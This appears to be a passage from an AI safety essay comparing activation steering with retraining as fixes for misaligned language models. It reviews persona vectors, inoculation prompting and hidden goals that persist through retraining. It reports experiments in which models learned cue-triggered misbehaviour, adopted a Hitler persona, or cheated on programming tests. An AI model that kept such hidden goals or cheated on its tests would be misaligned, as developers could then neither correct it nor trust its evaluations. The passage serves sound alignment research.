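Without a vector, training on examples that show the trait at strength t = 6 teaches the model to produce 6, and the developer then has to subtract 6 every time the model runs. If a vector supplies all 6 during training, the examples don't push the model to produce any itself. Its own contribution, s, stays at 0, so it doesn't have the trait once the vector is removed. A vector that supplied 8 would push s to −2, which might also be harmful.

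The finished model runs without steering, so it avoids the loss of capability that comes from steering each reply. But it learned everything else with its activations shifted, so a developer would have to measure whether it still performs well without the shift.

The calculation assumes that the vector matches what training would otherwise teach. Li and colleagues describe one way of making such a vector. Chen, Arditi and colleagues used this method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), taking the difference between a model's activations when it was instructed to be evil and when it was instructed to be kind.

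Li and colleagues doubt that bad training makes a model resemble one instructed to be evil. Across four models, the malice of the fine-tuned versions fell with distance from the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.75, compared with −0.08 when the same models were instead instructed to be evil. But the correlations varied a good deal between models. In Olmo the two were almost the same (−0.65 and −0.66), so the difference is less fundamental than Li and colleagues claim. Still, a vector made from instructions could miss part of what training changes, and the model would then learn that part as usual.

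Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, which is closely related to preventative steering but uses words instead of a vector. The developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior appropriate, then removes it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers matching Hitler's biography, mixed with many ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to a question in the format of those examples. It almost never did so when they included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training and removed it afterward.

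When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced a substantial rate. The model had evidently learned to connect the persona with the instruction's wording, regardless of its meaning. In another experiment, training a model on its own replies reduced the problem. With the original instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies and 21.6% after training on another model's.

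An added vector might likewise become a cue, so that the model misbehaves whenever something else moves its activations in the same direction. The simple calculation leaves this out because it uses one amount of the trait for every input. A developer could test for such a cue by adding back a small amount of the vector after training and checking whether the model reacts more strongly than one that never had the bad training.

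### Permanence and hidden goals

A steering edit normally lasts only while someone applies it. This makes it easy to undo if it does harm, but anyone who runs the model without it gets the old behavior back. Retraining changes the weights, so its effects stay with every copy of the retrained model, though later training might reverse them. If 35 training steps can remove most emergent misalignment, a short period of bad training might bring it back.

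These experiments support the argument that retraining only hides a goal. Brown and Young's agents kept their first goal through a second stage of training, and some language models misbehaved only when a cue was present. But in both cases, the new training left out the situations that would have penalized the old goal. The experiments don't show that a goal survives training that includes those situations, and the grid-world results suggest that such training can work very well.

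A developer can't easily include every such situation in the retraining data. Adding coding cues to the benign conversations would help with the insecure-code model, but only because the researchers knew what had made it misaligned. Searching for high-regret situations might help find others, but for a language model, the search would have to cover an enormous range of conversations and score each one reliably.

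Even so, the objection that a correction is superficial applies more strongly to steering than to retraining. Retraining might leave the old goal in the network, but steering changes none of the weights that produced the fault, so this worry would be an odd reason to prefer steering.

A direction found for steering can also help a developer who decides to retrain. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples and found that the toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests but scored zero on the main test of misalignment. After retraining, a developer could check whether the feature's activity had returned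 to its original level as well as whether the answers had improved. Normal activity on plain questions would not rule out a fault that appears only in response to a cue, so the check should include questions that resemble the bad examples.

A fair comparison of steering and retraining would start with a model in which researchers had planted a hidden goal. In an exercise run by Marks and colleagues (2025) and cited by Wang and colleagues, some teams used sparse autoencoders to find a language model's problem behavior without knowing what it was. The exercise tested whether people can detect a fault. To compare corrections, researchers could steer one copy of a model with a planted goal and retrain another until both did equally well on ordinary tests, then present both with cues that neither correction had used.

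Brown and Young's agents would be an easy place to start, since their first goals are known. Researchers could also train the steered and retrained copies briefly on the old goal, leaving the steering edit on, and compare how fast each relearns it with how fast a new agent learns it. If the retrained copy relearns the goal much faster than the new agent, retraining probably left much of the old goal in its weights.
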